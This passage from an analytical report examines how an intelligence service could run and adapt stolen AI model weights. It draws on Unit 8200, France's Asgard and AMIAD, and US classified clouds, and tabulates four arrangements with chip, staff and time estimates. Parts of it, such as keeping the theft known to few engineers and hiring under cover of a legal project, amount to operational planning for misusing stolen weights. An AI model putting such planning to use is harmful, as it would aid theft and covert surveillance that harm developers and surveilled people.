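Building a model for new dialects is also much harder than running a finished one. In 2023, open-weight models were weaker, and there was far less public software for training and serving models. A service would therefore probably need less outside expertise to run a stolen model now than Unit 8200 needed to build its own. Unit 8200's experience is better evidence of how hard it is to adapt a model.

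The unit did have training data that most developers lack. One source said it trained the model on 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance of Palestinians. Even everyday conversations with no intelligence value were useful, because they showed how people speak. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that much of the material was highly personal and came from people not suspected of a crime.

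If each Arabic word takes about two tokens, the collection comes to 200 billion tokens, four times as many as in the earlier example of continued pretraining. Training a model of V4-Pro's size on all of it would take about 56,000 H200-hours, or 13 days on the minimum of 182 chips. The size of Unit 8200's model has not been published, and it may be much smaller. Bulk interception can evidently supply enough text to teach a model a language or dialect. It would help less with missile design, because people seldom discuss that by phone.

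### What happened when suppliers said no

The Israeli army later bought access to OpenAI's model through Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to +972 Magazine. Fortune reports that OpenAI changed its terms in 2024 to allow national security uses, and that in February 2025 Google removed a promise not to use its AI for weapons and surveillance. A supplier's refusal can therefore be temporary, though a service cannot control when it ends.

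A supplier can also withdraw its consent. In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200 kept a huge collection of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure servers in Europe. After a review, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced on 25 September that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the collection out within days of the August story.

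Files are fairly easy to move if another company has space for them, but moving a model to another company's chips can take months. A service that lost the company running its only copy of a stolen model would therefore probably have more trouble than the Azure case suggests.

### France's own machine

France has gone furthest towards ownership. Its armed forces ministry created an AI agency, AMIAD, on 1 May 2024, and a month later the minister, Sébastien Lecornu, defended plans for a classified supercomputer. He said it was "unthinkable" to run AI on possibly classified material in a network that was not completely secure (C4ISRNET, 2024).

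On 24 October the Ministère des Armées (2024) announced that it had given the contract to the American manufacturer Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French telecom company Orange. The machine, called Asgard, is at Mont-Valérien, just west of Paris. It has no internet connection, and French citizens with security clearances maintain it. According to the OECD's *France Inaugurates Europe's Most Powerful Military AI Supercomputer* (2025), it launched on 4 September 2025. The ministry planned to have it fully operational at the end of that year.

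The ministry calls Asgard the most powerful classified AI supercomputer in Europe but did not announce its price or number of chips. Outsiders therefore cannot work out from the announcement how many copies of V4-Pro the machine could hold. The project belongs to a defence AI programme worth more than €2 billion up to 2030.

AMIAD's director, Bertrand Rondepierre, said in an interview with France's Ministère des Armées that the ministry had no comparable capacity for processing secret data before Asgard. An intelligence service in a large, rich country can therefore lack suitable accelerators simply because it has not yet bought them. France's experience suggests that a state with ready suppliers can correct this in about a year.

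Owning its computers did not make France independent of Nvidia. Rondepierre, who had worked at Google DeepMind, told parliament in January 2025 that Nvidia had a near-monopoly on the chips and that his agency had to buy them through partners. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2025), the record of that hearing, also includes his warning that the machine France was then buying would be obsolete within a few years. He said retraining a large language model for defence would take up all of "the current computer" for a more or less reasonable time. It isn't clear whether he meant Asgard, which was still on order, or an older machine.

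His main task for 2025 was to find ways to combine data. The ministry's secrecy rules, which developed around paper documents locked in safes, keep intelligence, tactical and logistics records apart. A service that wanted to fine-tune a stolen model on its files could face the same difficulty even if it had all the chips it needed.

### Three hundred experts and a contract with Mistral

AMIAD began with about fifty experts from elsewhere in the ministry and had 105 staff by January 2025. Its target was 300 experts in 2026. To reach that by the end of the year, the agency would have to add about eight people a month, slightly faster than it grew in its first eight months.

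Rondepierre told the Assemblée nationale that the ministry could not match private salaries, but that pay was no longer an obstacle under its new pay scales. He said many applicants wanted to work for their country for a few years, and the agency needed little advertising to attract them. He expected a good number to leave for industry later. His account is somewhat encouraging for other services that pay less than AI companies.

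State employees also built GenIAl.intradef, a generative AI chatbot service for staff of the Ministère des Armées. The ministry credits a data and AI team in its central administration with developing it, while AMIAD and other departments helped put it into service. The ministry's own teams could therefore serve a language model to a large staff, at least with a model they were free to use.

France still reached an agreement with an AI developer. In March 2025, the Ministère des Armées announced that AMIAD would sign a memorandum with Mistral, France's leading developer of large models (*Inauguration du pôle recherche de l'AMIAD par Sébastien Lecornu, ministre des Armées*, 2025). According to Army Recognition, a three-year framework agreement followed in December 2025, with AMIAD in charge of carrying it out.

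AMIAD wants 300 experts, more than five times the 30 to 55 people who could run, serve and adapt a stolen model by the earlier estimate. Rondepierre's reasons for still using Mistral were largely practical. He sees no reason to have his own staff build what a company can supply at the right quality, price and time. Mistral gets a respected customer and practice with unusual data, such as hyperspectral images, which record many more colours than the eye can see. Rondepierre also wants AMIAD to be able to work alone if outside models become unavailable, and admitted in 2025 that it could not yet do so.

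### Four ways to divide the work

These cases suggest four ways a service could run a stolen model. It can own everything and employ the staff. It can own the machines but borrow engineers. It can have a company host the model in a sealed facility that only cleared people may enter. Or it can give a company the weights, leave all the work to it, and use the model as an ordinary customer would.

The table combines the foreign cases with the chip and staff estimates from earlier sections. Its times run from the decision to the first useful answers and apply only if the model already works on the chosen chips.

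| Arrangement | Nearest case | What the service must supply | Time to set up | Whom it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service owns everything | Asgard and GenIAl.intradef | 8 to 40 H200s and 4 to 9 specialists for one copy | 3 to 6 months for a few servers, about a year for a large cluster | chip suppliers |
| Own machines, borrowed engineers | Unit 8200 | the same chips, with 2 to 5 of the specialists on loan | weeks if the machines are in place | the engineers and their employers |
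| Company hosts in a sealed facility | GPT-4 on Microsoft's top-secret cloud | money, security rules and a few supervisors | weeks to months in an existing facility, up to 18 months for a new one | the host, for chips, repairs and secrecy |
| Work handed over whole | Israeli use of OpenAI's model through Azure | money and people to use the answers | days to weeks | the company, for everything |

A service can best limit how many people know of the theft by owning all the hardware, and the hardware for one copy is also quite cheap. The lower figure of three months comes from the deadlines in PLA procurement requests, and a unit that already owns two suitable servers could start sooner. Asgard is the better guide to what running hundreds of agents would require. France also let defence companies use Asgard, and a Chinese service might face similar pressure to share an expensive machine.

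Borrowed engineers would suit a service that has chips but cannot get the software to work. The two to five people on loan would be the accelerator programmers and serving engineers in the smallest team. Israel had an advantage because its military had already trained its reservists and could call them back at short notice. A Chinese service could ask companies for staff under the intelligence law, but it would have to vet people it did not know. In both cases the borrowed engineers would eventually go home, so the service's own staff would need to learn the system before then, or the service would have to call the same people back whenever something broke.

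A sealed facility would solve the shortage of buildings and operators. The American version works well partly because the company's cleared engineers know which model they are running, so a service that hid the model's identity from its host would lose much of the benefit. Google's version, in which the company supplies machines for the customer's own building, might be a better compromise for a service that feared an administrator would copy the weights.

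Handing the whole job to a company would be quickest if the company already had spare chips and engineers. It would also let that company study a competitor's model and perhaps use it to improve its own. The service might accept this if the state's main aim was to speed up Chinese AI research. It would be the worst of the four options for a cyber unit that wanted to keep a new hacking tool secret.

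A state can use several arrangements at once. Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard new defense supercomputer* contrasts France's single machine with the American mix of military computing centres and classified clouds. A Chinese service could similarly keep one copy for its most sensitive work and have a company run a second copy for everyone else, although the second copy would largely undo the secrecy of the first.

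### What a thief would not get

Except for the model Unit 8200 built itself, these services used models that companies willingly supplied or published for anyone to use. Anthropic tailored Claude Gov to its customers' needs, OpenAI sends engineers, and Mistral has a three-year agreement to provide support. Each supplier can answer questions about its model's design and knows what correct output looks like.

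A thief would have to replace that help before any of the times in the table began. This might take a few weeks with H200s and a model that resembled published ones. With Ascends, a more realistic minimum is the roughly three months that Huawei needed for DeepSeek's R1. A company given the whole job would have to do the same work, so handing it over would save less time than Israel's purchase through Azure suggests.

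A Chinese service running a stolen model would also need more secrecy than France, which could hold a tender, announce its supercomputer and recruit 300 people for a stated purpose. The service could buy chips and hire AI engineers under the cover of a legal project, such as running DeepSeek's models, but could tell only a few of the engineers about the stolen model.

Suppliers can cut off these customers more easily than they could cut off a thief. OpenAI could refuse Unit 8200, and Microsoft could disable services that an Israeli unit relied on, but an American developer could not withdraw a copy of its weights that was running on a disconnected network in China. When OpenAI or Anthropic releases a better model, however, its government customers can get it from the company, while a thief would have to steal again or improve the old model.

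Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. If a Chinese service took a year to build its own large cluster, as France did, it might finish at about the time an open model caught up with the stolen one. A service that wanted to run hundreds of agents while the stolen model was still ahead would need an existing cluster, and most large clusters in China belong to companies or shared state centres.
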